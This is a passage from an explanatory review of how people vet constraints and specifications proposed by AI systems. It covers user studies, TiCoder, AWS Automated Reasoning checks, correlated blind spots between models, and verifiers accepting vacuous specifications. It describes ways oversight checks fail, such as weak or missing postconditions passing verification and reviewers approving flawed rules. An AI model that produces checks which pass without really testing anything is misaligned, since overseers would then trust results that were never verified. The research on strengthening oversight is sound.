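A reviewer might do better by working through concrete cases. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this idea with 55 participants, using a similar game. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. Participants judged ten specifications each, and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

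The control group only had to say whether a specification was valid. Two other groups first had to draw example routes that satisfied it. They needed three winning routes to call the specification valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, the software rejected any route that didn't satisfy the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
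| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no check | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with check | 67% | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight participants who gave up and four who did a separate think-aloud version. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, so drawing routes roughly doubled the time without a clear gain in accuracy. A small benefit remains possible, because each group had fewer than 20 people. The overall score of 65% isn't evidence of progress since the 2023 experiment, because there were two possible answers instead of three and guessing would give 50%.

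The routes help explain why the exercise achieved so little. When the software didn't check them, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy, so many participants had misunderstood what it allowed. But understanding a specification was not enough to judge it correctly. When a specification allowed the robot to lose, participants who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had probably found three winning routes and taken them as proof that the specification was valid, though three winning routes are little evidence that no losing route exists.

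One participant used a better method, by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and then checking whether the specification would prevent it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to look for such cases, or having software generate plans that only just satisfy the specification and show them to the reviewer. They did not test either idea. They also suggest trying reviewers who look for loopholes for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

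The bias towards approving did not clearly reappear in this experiment. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often participants judged it correctly. This may be because there were fewer answers to analyse, or because two of the groups had to do more work to approve a specification than to reject it. Approval bias is a plausible risk when people vet specifications, but it may depend on how they have to justify each answer.

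### Misreading the notation

Some reviewers approve the wrong constraint because they misread it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies *linear temporal logic*, a related notation that describes the order of events without exact times. The project began when two of the researchers attended a talk about robots in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the notation. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, although some of the audience knew the notation.

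Greenman and colleagues tested students from two years of a university logic course, as well as researchers who had used the notation before. Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table gives the share of answers that were wrong:

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
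| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them in every group, which favours having a model write them and a person read them. But even the researchers misread about one formula in seven, and these formulas were much shorter than a typical specification.

Many of the mistakes involved the word "until". In this logic, "red until green" means that the red light stays on until the green one comes on, and that the green one does eventually come on. About half of the 57 students overlooked the second part at least once. They would have thought that the formula allows the red light to stay on forever without the green one ever coming on.

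Another formula meant that whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next step and on again in the step after that. Several participants translated this as "the red light blinks forever". But a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, which only restricts what happens after the light has been on. A reviewer who wanted a blinking light and made this mistake would approve a specification that allows the light to stay off forever.

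*Z* is an older notation that describes programs using sets and logic. In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students near the end of a Z course, without time pressure. They answered 89% of questions about symbols correctly. On "if … then" statements, they got 83% right when there was a single condition, but 66% when one condition was inside another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations whose description didn't cover every situation. For example, an operation for adding an item had a precondition that left out some cases. The questions also differed in other ways, so the scores alone don't prove that omissions are the hardest thing to notice, but they fit the idea that people read what is on the page and don't ask what is missing.

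Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, connects such mistakes with research on everyday reasoning. His experiments with Z suggest that people make some of the same systematic errors with formal statements as with ordinary language. A specification's subject and its use of negation can both affect how people reason about it. Siu and colleagues, who summarise this work, add that even trained computer scientists relied on real-world knowledge when a specification mentioned familiar things. For example, a reader may take "if a book is on loan, it is not on the shelf" to also mean that any book missing from the shelf is on loan. Most missing books probably are, but the rule doesn't imply it, and a library that relied on the second reading would mistake stolen books for books on loan.

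According to the same summary, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the kind of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. That fits the results of Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, whose students knew most of the symbols but had more trouble working out what followed from them.

### Preferences and ratings

Asking people whether a specification is clear is easier than testing whether they can find its mistakes, but the two results may have little to do with each other. Siu and colleagues' participants found the English text easiest to work with, yet judged it no more accurately than the formulas. The 2026 user study of SpecSyn, a system for generating specifications, collected ratings but did not test whether participants could detect errors. Good ratings may matter for whether people want to use such a system, but they are weak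 evidence that those people would catch an incorrect specification.

A better test mixes known mistakes in with correct constraints and counts how many of each the reviewer accepts. It has to report the two rates separately, because a reviewer who approves everything would score 80% on the 100 candidates in the first example without removing any of the mistakes.

### Domain experts and informal constraints

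None of these experiments tested people on systems they had worked with for years. The students had never seen the Java classes before, and the capture-the-flag players had just learned the rules. Someone who has maintained a payroll program for ten years knows which unusual cases occur and may immediately think of an employee with two contracts, for whom a proposed invariant fails. They also know things about the program's purpose that a student couldn't learn from a printout.

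Still, such knowledge may not solve the problem. The rules of the robot games were simple, and the researchers had told participants exactly what counted as winning, so ignorance of the domain is unlikely to explain most of their errors. Participants struggled to work out everything a specification allowed, which a payroll expert would also have to do. Vinter's results also suggest that familiarity can lead people to misread a rule as matching what they already believe. Experts also overrated the specification in Lahiri's example, though a single case doesn't provide an error rate.

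These studies also tested only candidates from Daikon or the researchers, whereas people now have to vet candidates from language models. Daikon's mistakes may be easier to spot because they often look odd, such as the claim that a list always has between 7 and 13 elements. A model's mistakes may be more plausible, like GPT-4's false claim about shortening a road. A model can also explain why it proposed a constraint. Staats and colleagues recommended such explanations because they could help reviewers accept correct invariants more quickly and look for gaps in the argument for incorrect ones. But a convincing explanation of a false constraint could just as well make reviewers less accurate, and none of these experiments tested either possibility.

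People may also disagree about whether an informal constraint is correct, even when they understand it. The English text in the capture-the-flag experiment was a literal translation of a formula, with all its time limits and nested conditions. A rule such as "changing the name on a job application should not change the assessment" is much easier to read, so people would probably misunderstand it less often. But suppose an assessor uses the applicant's name to look up their published articles. One reviewer might regard this as a legitimate exception, while another might say that the rule should forbid it. Staats and colleagues could prove an invariant wrong by finding an input that broke it, but no input would settle this disagreement. Researchers would have to agree on the right answers before they could count the reviewers' mistakes.

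## Is checking a constraint easier than checking an answer?

Reviewers approve many incorrect constraints, but they also make mistakes when they judge answers directly. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) showed programmers five AI-written programs for a task and asked them to find the correct one. Without further help, the programmers succeeded in 40% of cases. So vetting constraints can be worthwhile even if reviewers often get it wrong, as long as they catch more errors than they would by reading the answers, or catch them with less effort.

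### A school timetable

Suppose a school has an AI system draw up its timetable every term. With 60 classes that each have 25 lessons a week, the head teacher would have to check 1,500 lessons. The constraint "no teacher is in two rooms at once" takes one line. She can approve it without knowing what the best timetable looks like, and a computer can then check every timetable the school produces against it.

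In another respect, the constraint is harder to judge. When she checks a finished timetable, she only has to consider the lessons in it, but before she approves the constraint, she should consider every timetable the school might want, including unusual ones. During exams, for instance, one teacher may supervise two adjoining rooms, so the constraint would reject a good exam timetable. In the experiments with Java classes and robot games, people often failed to think of such cases.

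The software may also show her the constraint as ∀t ∀p: |rooms(t, p)| ≤ 1, which means that each teacher t has at most one room in each period p. She has read timetables all her working life, but she may never have seen a formula like this. Even researchers sometimes misread short formulas in a notation they have used before.

Constraints aren't always shorter than answers. In Fan and colleagues' example, the annotation was more than twice as long as the C function. Some answers are also easier to judge than any constraint would be. Anyone can see at a glance whether a photo shows a tennis match, but would struggle to judge a general rule about what photos of tennis look like.

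A mistake about a constraint can also do more damage. If the head teacher approves a faulty constraint, the computer applies it every term, whereas a clash she overlooks in the autumn timetable doesn't affect the spring one. However, a constraint that is too strict keeps flagging good timetables until somebody questions it, while an overlooked clash may not be discovered until a class has no teacher.

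### When vetting pays for itself

A simple model shows when vetting takes less time than direct review. Suppose a reviewer vets k candidate constraints at r minutes each, or judges each answer directly in a minutes. After vetting, a share f of the answers raise an alarm, and each alarm takes t minutes to investigate. For N answers, direct review takes Na minutes and vetting takes kr + Nft minutes. The two are equal when

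N = kr / (a − ft).

For example, 40 constraints at 6 minutes each take 240 minutes to vet. If an answer takes 10 minutes to judge, and 10% of answers raise an alarm that takes 15 minutes, the alarms cost an average of 1.5 minutes per answer. Vetting then saves 8.5 minutes per answer, and 240 / 8.5 is about 28.2, so it pays for itself at the 29th answer. The result depends heavily on how long answers take to judge and how often they raise alarms:

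| Minutes to judge an answer | Answers that raise an alarm | Answers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 5 |
| 10 | 10% | 29 |
| 10 | 50% | 96 |
| 2 | 10% | 480 |
| 1 | 10% | never |

In the last row, investigating the alarms alone takes longer than judging every answer. This assumes each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate even when the answer takes one minute to judge, perhaps because the investigator also has to work out whether the constraint is at fault. If each investigation took only a minute, vetting would save time after 267 answers.

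Unsound constraints make vetting more work, because each one adds false alarms and so increases f. The school's mistake about exam supervision would create extra work every time it held exams.

The model compares only the time each method takes, not how many errors each one catches. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. With the figures from the first example, direct review takes 167 hours and might find 80 of them. Vetting the constraints and investigating the alarms takes 29 hours and might find 40. Using constraints takes 44 minutes per error found, compared with 125 for direct review, but it lets 60 wrong answers through instead of 20. If a missed error would do serious harm, the supervisor should also use some of the 138 saved hours to read answers directly.

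### Judging rules instead of labelling data

Using this model requires knowing how long people take to judge a constraint and how long they take to judge an answer. Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Weak Supervision*, measured something close to both on the same data. They wanted to train a program to tell positive reviews from negative ones. People usually prepare the training data by reading and labelling reviews one at a time. Boecking and colleagues instead asked people to judge *labelling rules*, such as "if a review contains the word 'superb', it is positive".

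The system creates a rule for every word that is neither very rare nor very common, and shows the user one rule at a time. The user says whether the rule would do better than chance on the reviews it applies to. The system uses the replies so far to predict which remaining rule the user is most likely to approve, and shows that one next. The approved rules then cast weighted votes on the label of each review, and the resulting labels become the training data.

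People judged rules about words faster than they labelled reviews, but they judged rules about photos more slowly than they labelled photos:

| Data | Judging a rule | Labelling one item |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews (median) | 4.2 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| IMDB film reviews (median) | 3.2 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Photos, sport or not (average) | 8.8 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

The difference comes from how much the user has to look at. A word is much shorter than a film review, but a rule for photos gave the same label to a whole group of similar photos. To judge it, the user looked at a cluster of about eight and another 15 from the wider group.

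Users also needed fewer judgements when they judged rules. After 200 rule judgements, the trained program was as accurate as one trained on about 600 labelled reviews for Amazon, or more than 1,000 for IMDB. At the average speeds, which are slower than the medians, judging rules would take 28 minutes instead of an hour and 43 minutes for Amazon, and 20 minutes instead of almost seven hours for IMDB. The comparison slightly favours labelling, because the labels came from a simulated person who made no mistakes, while real users mislabelled about 2% of the Amazon reviews and 9% of the IMDB reviews.

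All nine users had a background in computer science. More importantly, a labelling rule has to meet a much lower standard than a constraint. Users approved the rule that a film review containing "decent" is negative, which is reasonable if reviewers tend to write "decent at best". As a constraint, it would reject every positive review that praised a decent performance. The vote among many rules can make up for such errors, but a single unsound constraint raises a false alarm each time it fails. Constraints are also hard to judge because people have to search for exceptions, which they don't need to do when deciding only whether a rule beats chance. The experiment is good evidence that reading a short rule can save time, but it provides little evidence about whether people can judge a rule that must always hold.

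### TiCoder: questions about single cases

TiCoder, the system that asks users about inputs on which candidate programs disagree, avoids general rules altogether. One of its examples is a request for a function that recognises lowercase words joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". The request doesn't settle whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. A language model writes a number of candidate programs and, separately, a number of candidate tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and gives each test a score:

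score = (size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group),

where one group contains the programs that pass the test and the other those that fail it. If two programs accept "aa_bb_cc" and three reject it, the score is 2/3. A test that every program passes scores 0, because the user's reply could not eliminate anything.

TiCoder then shows the user the test with the highest score. If the user says that "aa_bb_cc" should not count, TiCoder discards the programs that accept that string and repeats the process with the rest. The user ends up with the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs. In the best case, each question halves the list, so seven questions could reduce 100 programs to one.

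A useless question can score highest. For a function that calculates the proportion of zeros in a list, the highest-scoring test used an empty list. Eight of 80 programs passed it, 11 failed it, and 61 crashed. Crashes don't count towards the score, so the test appeared to split the programs almost evenly. But the proportion is undefined for an empty list, and the reply "undefined" doesn't eliminate any of the programs.

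Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, nine from academia and six from industry. Each programmer did three tasks, each with a different assistant. The first assistant showed five programs, one of them correct. The second asked the programmer whether each of two tests was right, then removed the programs that contradicted the replies. The third gave only the input of each test and asked for the output.

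| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Yes-or-no questions about tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Programmer supplies the output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time are not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced participants' reported mental load.

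Part of the gain in accuracy may come from having fewer programs to choose from. With correct replies, three or four of the five programs remained, so a random guess would be right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%. This increase is too small to explain most of the gain. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that the tests also gave people something concrete to reason about. Programmers who saw only programs had trouble phrasing questions about a task until they made up an example themselves.

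The participants judged concrete examples, not general constraints, and they still had to inspect the remaining programs afterwards. The study therefore shows that judging a few small cases first makes it easier to judge a program, but not that people could safely skip the program and judge only the constraints.

The tasks also show how much a reviewer's answer can depend on what the proposer suggests. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the correct output is 0. All the participants who saw this output accepted it. Half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3, apparently because they looked for a gap inside the list. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that the first group might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it, which would have made TiCoder discard every correct program. They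 recommend letting users skip a question when they are unsure.

In a larger test, the researchers replaced the user with a reference program that always answered correctly. A single question raised the success rate of one version of GPT-4 on simple Python problems from 67% to 82%, and four more questions raised it only to 84%. Real users would gain less because they sometimes answer incorrectly.

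### Verifiable literate programming: reading a program in English

A few examples can miss a mistake that only affects other inputs. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, try to show users the whole program without requiring them to read code. Their system translates a Python program into restricted English, mostly by fixed rules. A loop might become "For each document in document_collection, extract keywords from document". If part of the program is a complicated algorithm, the text can state properties of the result instead of listing every step. For a sorting function, it states that the output must be in order and contain the same elements as the input.

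A language model then compares each part of the English text with the matching part of the user's request. Where the two may conflict, or where the request left something open, it highlights the line and displays a question. The user can accept the suggested change, keep the text, or write a comment, and the system corrects the program accordingly. Finally, a checker called CrossHair searches for inputs that break the properties the user approved.

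Yuan and colleagues collected about 200 bugs from each of two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, to find out what such a text could reveal. Two programmers judged that 82% of the DeepSeek bugs and 83% of the Claude bugs were recognisable in the English version. Almost half of these came from requests that had left something open, such as whether a function should report an error or silently return a default value. However, the programmers had seen the failed tests and error messages, so they already knew roughly what was wrong. A user without that information would probably find fewer of the bugs.

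The questions are meant to spare users from reading the entire text, but there can be many of them. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions per task on general programming problems. On long programs from finance, it asked 86 per task, or one for every four lines of code. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the program, so the rest took the user's time without correcting anything.

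Yuan and colleagues compared their system with TiCoder, ClarifyGPT and PInG in a study of eight people, four experienced programmers and four with little programming experience. ClarifyGPT asks about an ambiguous request before writing any code, and PInG lets users edit comments alongside the code. The study used eight tasks that the model had failed at first. One person from each group tried each system on each task, which gives 16 attempts per system.

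The new system slowed people down on short tasks. On longer ones, it was generally more accurate than the faster systems and faster than those of similar accuracy. Participants rated it highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using it. With so few attempts, the differences could easily be due to chance or to who took part.

In the paper's main results, the share of correct programs rose from between 29% and 73% to between 65% and 94%. These results come from simulated users that could consult the correct solution whenever the system asked a question. A real user may not have decided what should happen in an unusual case, or may not understand why it matters.

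Much of what users approve in this system is also closer to an answer than to a constraint. "Extract keywords from document" describes a step in one program, and another correct program might not contain it. Only the properties, such as "the output is in order", would carry over to a different program for the same task. The study doesn't report separately how well people judged the steps and the properties.

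A direct comparison would have to give two groups the same AI-generated answers, have one group judge the answers and the other vet constraints, and count how many wrong answers each group caught per hour. None of the three studies did this. Boecking and colleagues came closest, because they timed both kinds of review on the same data, but they measured the accuracy of a trained program and used a simulated labeller for one kind of review. Fakhoury and colleagues used real people for both kinds, but those who judged tests also inspected the programs. Yuan and colleagues had no group that only read the code.

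### Rules drafted from documents

Companies already use a version of this procedure. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool, Automated Reasoning checks, that compares the output of AI systems with written rules. A customer uploads a document, such as an employee leave policy, and the software drafts logical rules from it. According to AWS's documentation, a report scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document and links each rule to the statement it came from. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes these links as a way for users to check the rules against text they already know. After the review, the customer tests the rules and deploys them.

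This makes the reviewer's job easier than the head teacher's. She had to decide whether a constraint was right for every possible timetable, whereas an expert who follows the link only has to decide whether the rule means the same as a particular sentence. But another part of the document may qualify that sentence. If page 3 of an expenses policy limits hotels to €200 a night and page 9 exempts conference hotels, a rule drafted from page 3 alone will look correct when compared with its source.

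It also helps if the document is already nearly formal. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends clear rules that state a condition and an outcome, and advises against vague or subjective criteria. "Employees with less than one year of service get 20 days of leave" is suitable. "Managers should be generous in cases of hardship" is too vague, because the company would still need someone to judge each case.

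AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026) reports that Automated Reasoning checks cut engineering reviews of proposals for electric vehicle charging points at Amazon's logistics division from eight hours to minutes. An expert used to compare each proposal by hand with regional regulations and internal specifications. Now a language model extracts the technical details from the proposal, and the software checks them against rules drafted from the specifications.

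Under the cost model, a task like this is close to ideal. If there were 200 rules and experts spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 50 hours. Even if half the proposals then raised an alarm that took 30 minutes to investigate, the time saved would make up for those 50 hours after seven proposals.

However, vetting may take longer than reading each rule once. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* reports that customers found the repeated testing and correction of rules the most troublesome part of the process. The software now proposes corrections when a test fails, and a person has to approve each one. That saves the expert from writing logic by hand but creates more corrections to vet. A correction that makes one test pass may change the rule's effect on cases that no test covers.

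Some checks also produce no clear verdict. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a page on a personal website, lists "ambiguous" and "too complex" among the possible results, and notes that the tool leaves the customer's own software to handle them. Any of these cases that a person has to look at counts as an alarm in the cost model.

AWS claims the checks are up to 99% accurate, but this applies only to statements that the software can translate into logic without ambiguity. Both this figure and the eight-hour figure come from AWS, which sells the tool. Neither measures how many faulty rules the experts approved, or how many errors they would have caught by continuing to read the proposals themselves.

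### Examples or formulas?

Designers of such systems have to decide whether to show the reviewer examples or formulas. An example is easier to understand but settles only one case, while a formula settles every case but requires the reviewer to think about all of them. Lahiri regards the two as complementary, since people can use approved examples to test a formula, as with the filter for the sorting function.

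Asking reviewers to come up with their own examples may be less useful than showing them examples. Drawing routes didn't clearly help the people in Hurley and colleagues' robot game, but TiCoder's users did much better with its examples than without them. The tasks were very different, but one plausible reason is that TiCoder chose cases on which the candidate programs disagreed, while people in the robot game often drew ordinary winning routes that revealed nothing about the formula's weaknesses.

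The same method should work for choosing between candidate constraints. For the sorting function, "in order" and "each element is larger than the one before" both accept [1, 2, 3], but only the first accepts [1, 2, 2], so a question about the second list separates them. If every candidate has the same fault, though, they will all give the same result on the case that would expose it, so comparing them won't lead the software to ask about that case.

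*Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* describes a related feature AWS has added, which generates scenarios to show how the drafted rules apply. For the leave policy, it might present an employee who has worked for exactly one year. An expert may then notice that the document doesn't specify which allowance applies, even if the formula looked fine.

Examples can help people write rules as well as judge them. *Nemo* (Hsieh, Zhang and Ratner, 2022) selected informative items from a dataset and showed them to users, who then wrote labelling rules of the kind that Boecking and colleagues' system proposes automatically. Together with a better way of learning from the rules, this improved productivity by an average of 20% over the usual approach. Users still have to write the rules, but they know which cases they had in mind when they wrote each one.

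For some tasks, a general constraint is easier to judge than an example. Fakhoury and colleagues mention a user who has to give the 100th prime number. Few people could tell whether 541 is right without a long calculation, but many could approve the constraint that the result must have no divisors except 1 and itself. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about data analysis, where the output may be a statistic based on thousands of records. Nobody can check an average of 10,000 salaries by looking at it, but it is easy to see that the average can't be higher than the highest salary. That constraint would accept many wrong averages, so the reviewer learns less by answering this easier question.

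## Why do vetted sets of constraints leave gaps?

Experts had labelled GPT-4's specification for the common elements of two arrays "strong", although the empty list satisfies it. For arrays a and b, both of its postconditions are correct:

- For every value x: x is in the result ⇒ x is in a and x is in b.
- No value occurs twice in the result.

The symbol ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right". Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tested the specification on the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], which have 4 and 5 in common. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔, "if and only if", repairs the specification by also requiring every value in both arrays to be in the result.

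| Result | With ⇒ | With ⇔ |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | accepted | accepted |
| [5, 4] | accepted | accepted |
| [4] | accepted | rejected |
| [ ] | accepted | rejected |
| [6] | rejected | rejected |

Lahiri's tool altered the correct outputs in several ways, and the original specification rejected only 60% of the altered outputs. The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and it exposed at least two more that reviewers had wrongly labelled strong. One of these was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program could answer "one million" for the list [1, 5].

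*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 218 specifications from the same project. To show that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a second program that also satisfies it but gives a different output for some input. Reviewers had labelled 185 of the specifications strong, but 19 of those (10%) allow more than one output for some input. That isn't always a mistake, since the repaired specification for common elements also allows two outputs, [4, 5] and [5, 4], and either would satisfy most users. A specification can also be wrong when it allows only one output for each input, as one of them was.

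Such gaps also occur in serious systems. IronFleet's developers proved that its programs, which coordinate several computers, were correct. According to Silva and colleagues, other researchers later found that one of its specifications didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but when the researchers switched off the part that filters out repeated requests, the proof still succeeded.

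### Reviewers overlook what is missing

The experts had to notice that one half of the common-elements specification was missing. Psychologists have studied a similar task with *fault trees*, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. The experiments in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a car that doesn't start. The branches included the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and, last, "all other problems". In one version, participants imagined 100 such cases and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw one with three main branches removed.

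If people with the full tree assign 40 cases to those three branches and 5 to "all other problems", people with the shortened tree should assign about 45 to "all other problems", since the cars still fail for the same reasons. In the experiments, they assigned too few. Both students and experienced mechanics made this mistake.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The first accounted for much of the effect, the second added to it when the categories were unclear, and trust in the tree accounted for none of it.

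If the same is true of vetting, warning reviewers that the proposer is unreliable won't help much, because a suspicious reviewer still has to think of the missing constraint. Fault trees even have a branch for "all other problems", which reminds people that something may be missing, whereas a list of candidates to accept or reject usually has no such reminder. But estimating the causes of car trouble is quite different from reviewing a specification. The reviewer of a sorting function may know the problem well enough to write down both conditions before looking at the list.

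### Shared blind spots

A supervisor might ask a second model to propose constraints, hoping to find ones that the first model omitted. This helps less if the two models tend to omit the same things.

Suppose each of two proposers omits a particular constraint with probability p = 20%. If their omissions are independent, both omit it with probability p², or 4%. If the omissions have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

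p² + ρp(1 − p).

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%. The second proposer then supplies only 40% of what the first one omitted, instead of 80%. The difference grows when a task needs several constraints. The last column assumes that a task needs ten, and that a proposer who omits one is no more likely to omit another.

| Proposers | Chance that a given constraint is missing | Chance that all ten are present |
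|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 11% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 66% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 20% | 11% |

The same formula applies when one model writes a program and another proposes the constraints. An error gets through if the program gets something wrong that no constraint covers. If both models misunderstand the task in the same way, the constraints are least likely to cover what the program gets wrong. A proposer that reads the faulty program can also copy its error, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. All of this assumes that proposers omit constraints by accident.

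Zietsman (2026) summarises several recent studies that suggest language models make similar mistakes. In one from 2025, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen found that when several models vote on candidate programs, they often agree on the same plausible but wrong one. In another, the errors of models that wrote tests were tightly clustered, while human errors were more varied. But Zietsman notes that none of the studies measured how often a model overlooks another model's errors when given only the code. The correlation of 0.5 is therefore just an example, and the real figure may vary widely between tasks.

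Zietsman ran three small experiments on this question. In each, AI reviewers read five short functions without a specification. Every function contained one deliberate error. In the first experiment, the errors were textbook ones, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them in every run. In the second, the code broke conventions of particular professions. Claude found three of these errors every time and a fourth in four of five runs. It never found the fifth, an unsuitable method for estimating interest rates between two known values. In all five runs, it raised some other concern and declared the function correct.

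The third experiment used more obscure conventions and four reviewers. The table shows how many of five runs found the error:

| Convention | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserve for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in the energy industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
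| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex come from different companies but missed the same two errors. The first function swapped the fuel reserves for jets (30 minutes) and piston aircraft (45 minutes). In every run, Claude's output gave the swapped values as the official rule. If Claude had proposed a constraint for this function, the constraint might well have confirmed the error. For the second error, neither model identified the rule that a code for an external cause, such as a fall, can't be the main diagnosis.

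These experiments are weak evidence about how strongly models' errors are correlated. Each used only five errors, which Zietsman chose to test the idea instead of drawing them from real projects. Two of the four reviewers in the last experiment were based on Anthropic models. Tests written in advance caught every error, but whoever wrote them already knew where the errors were. Zietsman describes the results as directional. The experiments also tested models reviewing code, and a model might think of more when asked to propose constraints.

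Still, the results suggest that even dissimilar models can omit the same constraints, because some conventions rarely appear in the texts that any of them learned from. A second model can help with the fuel reserve, because Gemini knew the rule, but not with the diagnosis codes. A written source could help with both. In a first run of the second experiment, comments in the code stated the conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them because the reviewer could compare the code with the comments.

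Combining models worked better in Jing and colleagues' benchmark, but every bug there contradicted the documentation, so the models always had the information they needed to catch it.

### Filters let weak constraints through

A filter that tests candidate constraints only on correct answers lets weak ones through more easily than strong ones. A weaker constraint accepts every answer that a stronger version accepts, so it passes every test that the stronger version passes. For example, "the output is in order" passes whenever "the output is in order and a rearrangement of the input" does. The constraint "the output is a list" passes almost any such test, and so does a specification with no postcondition.

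Requiring proofs adds to the imbalance. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a verifier may accept a program because its specification is too weak, yet fail to verify a correct program with a correct specification because the proof lacks a strong enough invariant or an intermediate step. Suppose a proposer writes 50 strong specifications and 50 weak ones, all of them sound, and the verifier can prove 20 of the strong ones and 45 of the weak ones. If only the proved specifications reach the reviewer, 69% of them are weak, up from 50% of those proposed.

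Silva and colleagues give an example of a specification too weak to rule out a wrong program. The program has to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is higher than a given limit. The postcondition requires only that the result isn't negative. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the right answer is 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification. For 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications, the researchers could demonstrate the weakness just by replacing the program with one that returns default values, such as zero. The sample can't show how common such specifications are in practice, because it comes from a benchmark that includes weak ones on purpose.

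In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and software then translates them into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked such things as whether the program would eventually stop, but not whether its result was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a condition defined in a separate specification.

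The 1.9% is an imperfect measure of how many programs had good postconditions. Another 3.4% had postconditions written directly into the program, and some of these may have been good. A reference to a separate specification doesn't guarantee much, because the condition it names could be one that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues don't regard the missing postconditions as a fault in the original system. The example in that system's prompt has no postcondition and gives the expected results as statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model may have copied this form. Most of the programs worked, since 92.6% of attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the 99.1% verification rate was almost no evidence of this.

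The researchers also tested a system of their own that rejects any program without a postcondition referring to the separate specification. They used it on two sets of problems in the language Rust:

| Problems | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

A verified program that gives a wrong answer suggests that its specification allows wrong answers, though errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some of these failures. Programs that work can have poor specifications too. Of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests on the VeriContest problems, only 535 (41%) also passed all the benchmark's other checks, including one that the postcondition rejects known wrong outputs.

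None of this proves that filtering weakened the specifications. In the HumanEval experiment, the prompt is an equally plausible cause. Researchers would have to compare the candidates' strength before and after filtering to find out.

### Errors that no test of a given kind can detect

Even with a perfect reviewer, a long list of sound constraints can miss an error if the constraints are all of the same kind. For example, a route planner that doubles every distance will still give a route the same length in both directions, and the two halves of the route will still add up to the whole. Adding more constraints that only compare the planner's distances with one another won't expose the fault, but checking a single known distance would.

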